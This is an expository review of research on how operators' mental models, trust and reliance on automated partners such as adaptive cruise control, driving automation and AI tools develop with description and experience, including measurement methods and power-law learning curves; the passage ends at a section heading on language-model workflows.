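# How operators' mental models of automated partners change with experience

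## What a mental model of an automated partner is, and how it is measured

In the study of people and machines, a mental model is a person's beliefs about what a system is for, how it works, what it will probably do next and where it fails. People use these beliefs to predict the system's behaviour and to explain it afterwards. Mental models matter most in practice when a machine does part of a task on its own but a person remains responsible for the result. Examples include a pilot supervising an autopilot and an office worker who gives a job to a software agent and is accountable for its output. The person is usually called the operator, whatever their trade, and the machine is the operator's automated partner.

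Operators start with what others have told them about the system and revise their beliefs as they use it. Most evidence about this revision comes from drivers, pilots and operators of uncrewed vehicles. The system studied longest over repeated use is adaptive cruise control (ACC), a driving aid that holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap from the vehicle ahead.

### Two early accounts

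The phrase "mental model" was already in wide use when Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed it in *On Looking into the Black Box*, a report that became a journal article the following year, but they found surprisingly few explicit definitions. Engineers who studied manual control had used the phrase for at least twenty years, sometimes so broadly that it covered everything a controller knew. Rouse and Morris objected that research using such a broad definition could only conclude that people have to know something to do their jobs. They instead defined a mental model by its uses, as whatever enables a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain its functioning and current state, and predict its future states. They conceded that this definition does not fully separate a mental model from knowledge in general, though it does specify which knowledge counts and what people do with it.

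The psychologist Donald Norman watched people use devices and, in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), described their models as incomplete and unstable, because people forget the details of a system they have not used for a while. People also confuse similar devices and have little ability to "run" a model in their heads. They often perform extra physical actions to avoid planning. For example, a driver might cancel cruise control before every junction without working out whether the system could handle the junction.

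A researcher who tries to record an operator's mental model will probably capture only parts of it. Rouse and Morris doubted that a mental model has a single, fixed form.

### What a driver's model of cruise control contains

Switching ACC on puts it in standby. The driver then sets a speed, say 70 miles an hour, and the car holds it while the lane ahead is clear. When the car comes up behind a vehicle doing 65, the system slows it and keeps a gap the driver has chosen. If that vehicle changes lane, the car accelerates back to 70. Touching the brake returns the system to standby. The set speed is a maximum, and ACC on its own does not steer.

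The system also has limits, meaning conditions in which it does not work as it usually does. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, built several into a driving simulator. Their simulated ACC, patterned on that of a 2019 Toyota RAV4, did not register a slow motorcycle, or a car that had drifted towards the shoulder. A well-informed driver's model of such a system has at least these parts:

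| Part of the model | What the driver believes about ACC |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It spares me constant speed adjustments; watching the road is still my job |
| Function | It holds my set speed and slows for a vehicle it detects ahead |
| Current mode | I have just braked, so it is in standby |
| Predicted behaviour | When the van ahead moves over, my car will speed up |
| Limits | It may not detect a motorcycle or a stopped car |
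| Workarounds | I brake early when I see roadworks, and set the speed again afterwards |

A driver who is right about five of these beliefs can still get into trouble by mistaking the system's mode. For example, a driver might brake for a merging car, forget that braking cancelled the system, and then wait for it to keep the gap. This mistake is called mode confusion. According to the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), some engineers analyse it formally by modelling what the operator thinks the machine's state is. An automation surprise is any system action that the operator did not expect, whether because of mode confusion or for another reason.

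The last two rows of the table draw partly on the work of Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies expert judgement. When he and his colleagues began a project on petrochemical panel operators, who run complex plant from a control panel, they used the ordinary definition of a mental model as an understanding of how something works. A field study with eight operators led them to widen it. *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, a page by the training firm ShadowBox Training, lists the four components of the wider definition: how the system works, how it fails, workarounds and confusions. Klein also described this change in an interview with Farnam Street, a website about decision-making.

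A sample of eight people from one industry cannot show how common such knowledge is or how much of it an operator needs. But there is a strong case for counting knowledge of failures as part of the mental model, because an operator who remains responsible for the result has to know when to step in. Carney and colleagues' test of drivers' understanding accordingly has 15 questions on the limits of ACC and eight on what it does.

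### Schema, situation awareness, trust and reliance

Writers do not always distinguish mental models from several overlapping concepts. A schema is a general pattern in memory, built from many episodes, that the operator uses to predict what will happen in a given kind of situation. For example, drivers have a schema for when a vehicle ahead pulls out and reveals something slower. They would have this knowledge of traffic even without automation, whereas their mental model is of how their own car's cruise control works. The distinction is not sharp, and Rouse and Morris cite researchers who treated mental models as special cases of schemas.

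Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening now and what is about to happen next. A study of freight train drivers (called locomotive engineers in the US) shows how it draws on knowledge that the operator already has. The Federal Railroad Administration's *The Expert Locomotive Engineer's Mental Model* (2021) describes five pairs, each with one expert and one novice, who drove a simulated train. The person at the controls could not see out of the window, so the two had to talk. When the expert was at the controls, 68 per cent of the exchanges that the researchers coded for meaning were checks on whether the condition for a planned action had been met. The experts already knew what they planned to do and what should trigger each action, so they talked mainly to find out which trigger had occurred.

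John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in 2004 as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, meaning what they actually let the system do. An operator's reliance does not always match their trust. One driver may praise adaptive cruise control (ACC) but keep a foot over the brake, while another may doubt it but leave it on because the commute is dull. Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches the system's capability, or how closely their confidence matches the accuracy of their own understanding.

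In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, a guide to evaluating systems that explain themselves, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesize that good explanations help users build a good mental model, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They warn against assuming that a user who performs well must have a good model.

### Transparency, explanation and feedback

Three more terms concern the information that reaches the operator. Transparency, the broadest, is information that lets the operator understand a system's aims, reasoning, state, expected behaviour and limits. Some designers divide it into levels. It can come from a dashboard, a training course or a warning in a manual. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that a machine must be observable and understandable to work as a team member. They base this on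 research on human teams, whose members have to be able to predict one another.

Feedback is information about the system's current state and the results of its actions. In the simulator used by Carney and colleagues, the instrument panel showed whether adaptive cruise control was on, the set speed and the chosen gap. An explanation is an account of why the system did or will do something, such as that the car slowed because the sensor detected a truck in the next lane. Whether an account explains anything depends on who receives it, so Hoffman and colleagues treat explanation as an interaction. They list questions that can prompt an explanation, including how the system works, what it just did, what it will do next and how to avoid its failures. A display of the set speed arguably answers the question of what the system will do next, but none of the others.

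### How researchers measure a model

Researchers cannot observe a mental model, so they infer it from what operators answer, say or do. The quickest method is a true/false test. Carney and colleagues followed new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) for six months and gave them 20 statements to judge. One statement about function, "Adjusts the speed to match faster vehicles ahead", is false because ACC does not speed up beyond the speed the driver has set. Another, about a limit of the system, is true: "May not correctly detect stopped vehicles in your lane".

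True-or-false items like these are easy to score and repeat. But a driver who guesses will get about half of them right, and a statement about stopped vehicles may suggest the idea to someone who had never thought of it. The wording can also be ambiguous. ACC speeds up behind an accelerating car when it is below its set speed, so a driver who understands the system could reasonably answer "true" to the first item. The answer key also describes a typical system, while the participants owned various makes whose functions and limits differ.

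Confidence ratings partly solve this problem. A wrong answer given with high confidence suggests a false belief, while one given with no confidence suggests a gap in knowledge, which is less dangerous because the driver is aware of it. Carney and colleagues measured confidence on a four-point scale and divided by four to get a percentage. The lowest confidence score is therefore 25 per cent, whereas guessing yields about 50 per cent correct answers on the true/false items. The difference between the two percentages would be a poor measure of calibration, but a rise in confidence without a rise in correct answers is still informative.

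In a prediction task, the researcher presents a case and asks what the system will do next, which is closer to how operators use a mental model on the job. But people can predict correctly for the wrong reasons. In one of the simulated events, ACC slowed the car on a curved ramp because it registered a truck in the neighbouring lane as a vehicle ahead. A driver who believes that ACC slows for curves would have predicted this as well as a driver who understands the sensor, and their predictions would differ only on an empty curve.

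Schrills and Franke (2020) point out in *How to Answer Why* that researchers cannot tell from a count of correct predictions which error in a mental model caused the wrong ones. The model may lack relevant knowledge, include irrelevant knowledge, or connect the pieces wrongly, as with the driver who knows that curves matter but is wrong about why. To find such faults, they propose a mock AI system whose rules the researcher knows in advance. Participants would watch it classify patients and then try to reconstruct the rules from a list. They report no results, and the method works only where somebody knows the rules, which is seldom the case for a system that learned them from data.

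Asking operators to explain a puzzling event would also separate the two drivers on the ramp. Carney and colleagues combined prediction with explanation by asking how the ACC might behave, and why, in three open scenarios, including one with two cars on a curve. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate one way to score such answers, using an expert's account of ordinary cruise control. They break the account down into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, and the share of these that appears in a user's account suggests how complete the user's model is. This method favours people who talk like engineers. For example, one of the propositions concerns a magnet on the drive shaft, which a driver doesn't need to know about. People also learn by explaining, so monthly interviews may improve the mental model they are meant to measure.

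In a think-aloud interview, the operator talks while working. The transcripts are rich but slow to analyse, and Rouse and Morris considered them better for generating hypotheses than for testing them. Talk reveals what people are thinking about more than how they think, and it distorts spatial knowledge. Air traffic controllers, for example, had trouble putting their "picture" of the traffic into words. Process control operators described what they would do, then acted differently. Pairing an expert with a novice, as in the railway study, makes the talk more natural but creates other problems. The railway researchers had hoped to use the number of questions an expert asked as an indicator of how often the expert updated his or her model, but the experts asked too few for this to work, possibly because they could read much of what they needed from the track chart.

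Researchers can also study mental models through gaze, which doesn't require operators to talk. Psychologists have long used mental models to explain how people scan displays, so where operators look can be a clue to where they expect something to happen. It is only a weak clue to what they expect. A driver watching a motorcycle may be getting ready to brake or may be waiting for the car to brake. Victor and colleagues, in the subtitle of a 2018 article that Carney and colleagues cite, describe this problem as "Incorrect prediction despite eyes on threat and hands on wheel".

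### From the test to the road

Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method to measure mental models, because results on different tasks often disagree. They cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour. The mismatch that matters most for safety is between how operators answer questions about a system and how they act when using it.

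A driver answering the item on stopped vehicles has time to think and is told what the hazard is, but in the simulator the hazard appeared without warning. The car was following another at 65, with the set speed at 70, when the vehicle ahead moved left and revealed a slow motorcycle. ACC did not detect the motorcycle and began to accelerate, and traffic in the left lane made it difficult to swerve quickly. The driver had to recognise that the system's limit applied here, conclude that the car would not slow down, and brake. ACC had detected a slow vehicle that appeared in much the same way earlier in the drive, so it was not foolish to wait a moment to see what the system would do, but waiting left less time to brake.

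Carney and colleagues compared test scores with the time to the first braking or steering response for the 27 drivers who completed the simulator session. They found no significant correlation in any of the three events they analysed, which they attributed to the small sample. They then added drivers from an earlier experiment, in which screening and training had produced one group with strong mental models and another with weak ones. In the combined data, higher scores went with faster responses in all three events. This is decent evidence that understanding is linked to action, but weaker evidence that a few more points on the test would make a particular driver quicker, because the training may also have made people more ready to brake.

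Good performance does not prove good understanding. Hoffman and colleagues cite research on simulated industrial process control in which operators ran the process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Similarly, a driver who cancels adaptive cruise control whenever a motorcycle comes into view will be safe enough but may not know what the sensor can detect.

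## Where the first model comes from

Operators usually have some expectations of a system before they first switch it on. For example, a driver who cancels cruise control when they see a motorcycle may have read the manual, heard a friend's story or had a fright in a previous car. According to Mueller and colleagues, instructions, explanations and experience all shape a user's mental model.

Some of these expectations come from earlier systems. A driver who knows ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed whatever is in front, will understand the set speed at once but has to learn that the car now slows by itself. Pilots moving to a new aircraft also bring habits from the old one, some of which no longer fit.

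A product's name is a short description of it. "Adaptive cruise control" suggests an improved version of something familiar. Some carmakers sell more capable driving aids under names such as Navigate on Autopilot, although the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over quickly. The effect of a name is hard to isolate because buyers usually encounter it along with advertising and a sales pitch. Researchers can test full descriptions more easily because they can control who reads which description.

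### Three descriptions of one cruise control

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, gave drivers different descriptions of the same system. They selected 51 people from 396 applicants and put them in three matched groups of 17. The first group read a realistic description that covered all the system's potential failures. The second read an idealised description that mentioned no failures. The third read an incorrect description with added failures that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. The researchers tracked the drivers' mental models, trust and acceptance, which is roughly how willing they were to have and use the system.

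| Description | Beliefs about ACC | Trust and acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Served as the standard for the other two groups | Rose steadily |
| Idealised | Moved towards those of the realistic group | Slightly higher at first, then fell steadily without recovering |
| Wrong | Moved towards those of the realistic group, as failures that never happened faded | Lower at first, then rose steadily |

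Experience therefore corrected much of what the descriptions had got wrong. But Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also reports how often the drivers completed a visual task during each drive, which indicates where their attention was in the meantime. A driver who expects trouble should neglect such a task and watch the road. Drivers with the realistic description did this as potentially critical situations developed. Drivers with the idealised description did it only after they had met the failure once, so their attention was more likely to be elsewhere the first time, when a failure on a real road could cause a crash.

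The wrong description bought some extra caution, but not for long. Drivers were already less watchful for the non-existent failures on the second drive.

### Why trust did not follow belief

After the drives, the group with the idealised description understood the system much as the realistic group did, so beliefs about what the system can do do not alone explain the difference in their trust. Beggiato attributes the difference to the effort of revising a mental model, with more effort leading to lower trust and acceptance. ACC failures that drivers knew about in advance did not reduce trust, because they matched what the drivers expected and required no revision.

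The effort explanation doesn't fully fit the third group. These drivers had read about failures that never happened, so they also had to revise their models, yet their trust rose. Beggiato could answer that unused beliefs fade on their own, which takes no effort. It seems at least as likely that the direction of the surprise matters, and that people don't trust a system less when it turns out better than described.

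Neither point fully explains why trust kept falling in the idealised group. The track was the same each time, so by the third drive the failures were no longer much of a surprise. Perhaps these drivers had learned that the description was unreliable and wondered what else it had left out. The experiment cannot separate this suspicion from effort or disappointment. Researchers could test for suspicion by giving the group a complete list of failures after the first drive and seeing whether trust recovered.

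The size of the effects is uncertain because each group had 17 drivers and no one was in danger. Trust also rose in a road study of ten drives that the dissertation describes, in which all the drivers had read the owner's manual first. But failures do not always reduce trust. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) studied 26 drivers, some of whom already used ACC. The drivers' mental models became more accurate after the system failed, but their trust did not change. Again, beliefs and trust did not change together, although in the idealised group trust had fallen.

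### First impressions from the system's own performance

Operators who get no description of a system, or skip it, have to form a model from whatever the system does first. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) controlled what users saw first in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*. Anchoring is the tendency to give early evidence too much weight in later judgements. The participants, 110 students after exclusions, used an AI search tool to find actions and objects in 30 cooking videos and decide whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four of the rules involved things the tool recognised reliably, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. About half the students saw the tool's strengths first, and the rest saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations,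 including the video segments behind the tool's answer and its confidence in what it had detected.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first, probably because they had learned to accept its answers and kept doing so when they got to the pineapples. Students who saw the weaknesses first, however, underestimated the tool's accuracy on the things it was good at and were less sure of their estimates. The effect of order was modest, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in mistakes.

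Nourani and colleagues conclude that starting with strengths produces a better mental model, but this holds only for the model of the strengths. The groups did not differ in how accurately they judged the weaknesses. Students correctly predicted the tool's answers for new images about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Explanations made students more confident in these predictions but did not improve them. Explanations also did not remove the effect of order on mistakes.

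First impressions may matter more to people who know the subject. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes an experiment with an image classifier whose overall accuracy was constant but whose errors came either early or late. Early errors lowered domain experts' trust over the session. Nourani and colleagues report that novices adjusted their trust to what they saw. Experts can presumably recognise errors that novices may miss.

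More recent work gives less reason to worry about order. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box supposedly marked where an AI system had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment the system was right on 60 per cent of 40 images overall, but its accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent halfway through for one group, fell from 80 to 40 for another, and stayed level for a third. The second experiment had two sessions, and participants believed that the system had been updated in between. Order had a small effect on how much people agreed with the system within a session, and none between sessions. It did not affect how accurate or trustworthy they thought the system was.

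The two results are compatible if first impressions matter most where the tool's answers are hard to check. A person looking for a face can judge each box directly, even in a blurred picture, and can correct it. Nourani's students had to watch videos to check whether the tool was right, so it was tempting to go by its record so far. This is only a guess, since the experiments differed in many other ways.

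A good introduction does not necessarily fix the problem either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI system's estimate of the probability of melanoma, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced the estimate. Beforehand, some participants saw examples in which the system was confident, some saw examples in which it was unconfident, and others saw both or neither. Seeing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference to their trust. One further group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the system's answer a great deal. Compared with the group that saw no examples, these participants rated individual cases differently, but their overall trust in the system did not differ.

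The particular set of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how closely people's case-by-case trust matched the system's performance, and the introduction added about 3 per cent. Some of this difference may come from the measure itself, because Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with the system's level of performance, which differed between sets of cases. In the raw trust ratings, the set of cases explained roughly 6 per cent of the variation and the introduction roughly 5 per cent.

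Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, although their statistical models of its change over time did not give reliable results. Much improvement would have been surprising, because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, and a participant who trusted a wrong answer had no way to find out. A driver whose car fails to slow down gets feedback at once. The realistic description of ACC also concerned situations that drivers could recognise on the road, whereas a warning about rotated images is hard to apply to a particular photograph.

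In Ventura's study, people's initial inclination to trust AI systems was among the most consistent predictors of trust. In *User Profiling in Human-AI Design*, Nourani, Hashky and Ragan (2024) suggest surveying users about their beliefs and attitudes towards technology and using the answers to anticipate bias, instead of looking for one solution that suits everybody.

### Judging a language model as one would a person

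People tend to understand a new partner through the partners they already know, most of whom are human. Mueller and colleagues observe that users imagine themselves doing the system's work. This is a poor guide to cruise control, which can overlook a motorcycle that a driver would easily see.

It is an especially tempting guide to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they produce fluent text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other reasons why people attribute human qualities to AI systems, including the tasks the systems perform, the setting in which people meet them and the words used to describe them. Descriptions matter here, as they did for ACC. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions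 could change which mental capacities people thought the models had and, to some extent, how much people relied on the models.

Operators also compare a model with people when they infer its abilities from its answers. A person who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, imagine a language model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it succeed may give it all their mathematics, and get worse results on average than they would from a weaker model that can plainly do only arithmetic.

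To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that were likely to. A statistical model trained on the responses predicted a 46 per cent chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, and a 32 per cent chance after a right one. Wrong answers to simple questions lowered people's estimates particularly sharply. When a model got a basic question about colour wrong, people also expected it to do worse at chemistry, but a right answer raised their expectations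 little.

Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the real performance of eight language models. For each question they computed the score

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, *b* is the person's estimated probability of a correct answer, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. A person with these priorities would use the model whenever *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). With *α* = 1 that means a 50 per cent chance of success, and with *α* = 99 it means 99 per cent, as might suit medical advice. After rescaling, 1 is the best possible score. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest at the 50 per cent threshold, with 0.569. At 99 per cent it came last, with 0.379, while the small model Alpaca scored 0.392.

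The researchers read this as a sign that larger models can give people false confidence. The reversal is real but small, and the expectations came from the statistical model, not directly from people. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and the rescaling gives no credit for getting fewer wrong. So the result suggests that GPT-4's mistakes were slightly harder to anticipate than those of smaller models, but it does not show that people using GPT-4 would meet more mistakes overall. Mistakes that are harder to anticipate are still a worry for someone who checks only the answers that look doubtful.

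The survey asked about language models, not people, so it does not by itself prove that participants were treating the models as human. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) does interpret the survey this way, along with work by Dreyfuss and Raux. It also cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 could make management consultants perform worse on tasks that were outside its abilities but seemed similar to ones it did well.

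GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models fail on fewer questions of this kind, but that alone would not make their remaining failures easier to predict. Users have changed too. Vafa and colleagues expected that people might generalise differently as they came to understand language models better, and recommended repeating the measurements over time. Until that is done with current models, the 2024 figures should be treated as evidence that the mismatch can occur rather than as an estimate of its current size.

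Human standards can also make operators too pessimistic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, an underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion, which for a language model can depend on the format of the request. For example, a model tested on whether it can track another person's mistaken belief may be unable to answer in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to the incorrect one. An operator who tries a model once, with an awkwardly phrased request, may wrongly conclude that it cannot do the task.

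## How quickly operators learn a system through use

Most operators get many chances to correct a bad first impression of a system. How many they need depends on how learning is measured. Drivers feel comfortable with a new driving aid within a few drives, but their answers to questions about it improve more slowly and can get worse.

### The power law of learning

Practice usually brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. Researchers often describe this pattern with a formula that they credit to Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), the power law of learning:

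*P*(*N*) = *a* + *b*·*N*^(−*c*)

*P* is performance on trial *N*, measured, for example, by a test score, completion time or rating. The parameter *a* is the level that performance approaches if practice continues indefinitely. On the first trial *N*^(−*c*) equals 1, so performance is *a* + *b*, and *b* is therefore the starting level minus the final level. It is negative for measures that rise with practice, such as test scores, and positive for those that fall, such as completion times. The parameter *c* is the learning rate. Each time the number of trials doubles, the remaining distance to the final level is multiplied by 2^(−*c*), so it halves if *c* = 1 and falls to a quarter if *c* = 2.

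The formula describes how whatever the researcher measures improves over time. If the measure is drivers' own ratings of how well they know a system, the curve shows how their sense of knowing it grows, whether or not their beliefs are right.

### Ten drives on one route

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) studied 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC). The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a test car along the same route ten times within two months. Their self-rated learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of learning and stabilized at a fairly high level after the fifth drive, or 185 km and about 3.5 hours of driving. Most of the learning came during the first drive, according to *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*.

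As these ratings improved, the drivers' mental models tended to lose limits that the drivers had all read about in the manual but never met on the road. Uneventful driving feels the same to a driver whether a limit is real or invented. Drivers in Beggiato and Krems's simulator ended up with more accurate models when they forgot the invented failures, but the limits on the road were real, so forgetting them made the models less accurate.

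Beggiato and colleagues think that knowledge of a limit fades unless experience activates it, and recommend reminding drivers periodically. But the drivers may have remembered the warnings and stopped believing them after many drives without trouble. If they had come to think the manual was overcautious, a reminder might do little.

The levelling after five drives is also hard to interpret because the route was always the same. The weather and traffic varied, but by the sixth drive the drivers knew every bend. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations in which a driver has seen the system work, as well as by time or distance. A driver who has watched a car keep its lane through the same wide motorway curve a hundred times is still inexperienced by this measure. The drivers may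 therefore have stopped learning because they met few new situations on the route, even though they still had much to learn about the system.

Another road study, *Use of adaptive cruise control functions on motorways and urban roads* (2015), supports this view. Drivers repeated a course that included both kinds of road, and experience affected how much they used ACC and how they chose the shortest following gap on urban roads. The researchers concluded that the time drivers take to master a function depends on the function and the type of road. Even six months of owning a car with ACC brought only "some improvements" in knowledge, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022).

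Walker and colleagues accept that system limits drivers don't encounter drop out of their mental model, but think that varied experience helps drivers make better guesses about unfamiliar situations. A driver who has seen adaptive cruise control fail to detect a motorcycle, for example, might reasonably worry about a bicycle. Drivers need to see at least one informative failure to make this kind of inference, and on a quiet route they may never see one.

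### Feeling familiar and knowing the answers

In *Learning and Development of Mental Models During Interactions with Driving Automation*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues studied 52 BMW employees who spent about an hour in a simulated car with two automated systems. One was at Level 2 on the car industry's scale of automation, meaning the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to supervise it. The other was at Level 3, where the driver does not have to watch constantly but must be ready to take over. The study measured both how well the drivers felt they were learning and how well they understood the systems.

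The two systems drove identically but differed in what they required of the driver and in when the driver could switch them on. Level 2 was available at any time, but Level 3 worked only when the car offered it, was travelling below 130 km/h and was properly positioned in its lane. The hour consisted of five blocks, and in each one the drivers switched six times between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3.

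The drivers rated their own learning on four items, each from 0 to 100, once before the drive and again after each block. The researchers fitted a power law to the average ratings on each item. The curve for the first item was

*P*(*t*) = 86.58 − 55.36·*t*^(−1.825)

Here *t* counts ratings, not blocks. There were six ratings, so *t* = 1 is the rating before driving and *t* = 6 is the rating after the fifth block. The formula gives these values:

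| *t* | When drivers gave the rating | Fitted rating | Distance to the final level of 86.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before driving | 31 | 55 |
| 2 | After block 1 | 71 | 16 |
| 3 | After block 2 | 79 | 7 |
| 4 | After block 3 | 82 | 4 |
| 5 | After block 4 | 84 | 3 |
| 6 | After block 5 | 84 | 2 |

About 72 per cent of the increase came between the first two ratings. The other three items followed a similar pattern. Across all four, the fitted ratings began between 31 and 43, reached 63 to 71 after one block and ended between 79 and 85. Some of the early increase probably occurred because drivers had little basis for rating themselves until they had tried the systems.

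Each curve accounts for at least 99 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. However, a formula with three adjustable parameters can fit almost any six points that rise steeply and then flatten out. The close fit is therefore good evidence that the ratings levelled off early, but weak evidence that they followed a power law rather than some other curve of that shape.

The results were different on the test of understanding. Drivers rated their agreement with statements about each system on a seven-point scale. Six of the statements tested their understanding, and the correct answers to these for Level 2 and Level 3 were at opposite ends of the scale, so a driver who could not tell the systems apart would do badly on at least one system.

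Before they drove, drivers already answered the two statements about monitoring differently for the two systems, presumably because the experimenter had told them that they did not have to watch Level 3 constantly. On three other statements, the difference between their answers grew steadily over the blocks. On the last statement, about lane position, a difference appeared only after the fourth block. After block five, the average answers still fell short of the correct ends of the scale, and some drivers did not have an accurate model.

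Lane position probably took so long to learn because a driver whose car was well positioned whenever they pressed the button would get no sign that position mattered. Even a failed attempt would be ambiguous, because Level 3 was always unavailable for the first ten seconds after the instruction to switch it on. A driver who pressed the button too early, waited and tried again would reasonably conclude that the system just needed time.

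Drivers were also free to do another task while the automation was on. Walker and colleagues point out that such tasks can keep drivers from observing how the system behaves, so drivers may spend much less time learning about the system than using it.

Forster and colleagues counted how many times drivers shifted their gaze between the road, the instruments, the controls and the other task while switching systems, and found that the count fell quickly with practice. For the switch from manual driving to Level 2, the fitted count fell from 44 in the first block to 12 in the second. For the switch from Level 3 down to Level 2, it fell more gradually, from 32 to 17 and then to about 10 by the fifth block. But people who finish a task sooner have less time to look around, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for this.

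Behaviour in general seems to follow the same course, since *Learning to use automation* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) also found that drivers' interaction with automated driving systems fitted the power law. A driver can therefore become fluent at operating a system before understanding it. The ratings and the test used different scales, so a rating of 84 cannot be compared directly with a test answer. But their timing clearly differed, and a trainer who stopped when drivers' ratings levelled off would have stopped too early.

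### When more driving does not help

More use does not always improve an operator's mental model, even early on. In Manser, Campbell and colleagues' *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, 48 drivers in Texas used simulated Level 3 and Level 4 systems twice each, for about 15 minutes each time. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe state without the driver's help, within the conditions it was designed for. The drivers repeatedly answered 11 multiple-choice questions about how to operate the systems, how the car would behave and what the driver should do.

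Their average score rose from 43.5 per cent to 60.7 per cent after a training video and a short practice drive without automation. Scores then changed much less:

| System | After the first drive with it | After the second drive with it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 63.1% | 58.0% |
| Level 4 | 69.3% | 73.8% |

Neither the fall for Level 3 nor the rise for Level 4 was statistically significant, but the difference between the two systems grew significantly, from about 6 percentage points to about 16. On this evidence, instruction improved drivers' answers more than driving did, although some of the early gain may have come from seeing the same questions twice.

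Manser and colleagues attribute the better scores for Level 4 to its more stable behaviour. The Level 3 car wandered in its lane where the markings had faded and followed a motorcycle too closely, while the Level 4 car handled both situations correctly. The Level 4 questions may also have been easier. If the right response to most situations was to do nothing, a driver who had seen the car handle them could answer correctly without knowing how it did so. The second Level 3 drive also included a serious failure, in which the car went straight on at a curve until the driver took over, so its lower score does not show the effect of practice alone.

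Half of the drivers had a display that changed colour, flashed and beeped when the system had difficulty detecting something. The display helped somewhat in the motorcycle scenario but made no difference to overall accuracy. This may be partly because it gave the same signal for a motorcycle as for faded lane markings, so drivers had to work out the cause themselves.

### What an average curve hides

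A group's average can rise smoothly even when each person learns suddenly. Suppose that 16 drivers each suddenly realise that touching the brake cancels cruise control. Eight realise it on the first drive, four on the second, two on the third and one on the fourth. The share who know it after each drive is 50, 75, 88 and 94 per cent, which looks like gradual learning.

Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, looked for such jumps in scores from Lumosity, a website of brain-training games. They analysed 25,280 individual learning curves of 500 scores each, from four games that tested memory, attention, speed and verbal fluency. When they averaged the scores for each game, a single power law accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. But most individual curves were better described by two or three separate power laws, one after another.

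Scores dropped at 78 per cent of the points where one curve ended and the next began, but in more than 80 per cent of cases the new curve overtook the old one within 50 rounds. Donner and Hardy think players improve gradually with one strategy, then switch to a better one that lowers their scores a little at first. They inferred the strategies from the scores rather than observing them. They also considered forgetting as an explanation, but it would account only for the drops, not for the higher scores that followed.

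The single smooth curve was still a decent approximation for individuals, accounting for 86 per cent of the variation after allowing for random noise, compared with 91 per cent for the curves with several pieces. The players were unusually persistent, since the analysis included only people who had completed a game at least 500 times. Supervising a car is also very different from playing a game that lasts about a minute. The study shows that averages can hide jumps, but not how often operators' mental models change in this way.

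The driving studies could not have detected such jumps by the same method. Donner and Hardy required at least 50 scores for each piece of a curve, whereas the road study had ten drives per person and the BMW study six ratings. The late change on the lane-position statement in Forster and colleagues' test could mean that all the drivers slowly became surer, or that a few suddenly discovered the rule in the fourth block. Each driver's answers would help show which happened. If understanding does come in jumps, "five drives" describes the group, and a particular driver may not be ready after the fifth.

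### Twelve users of a language-model workflow

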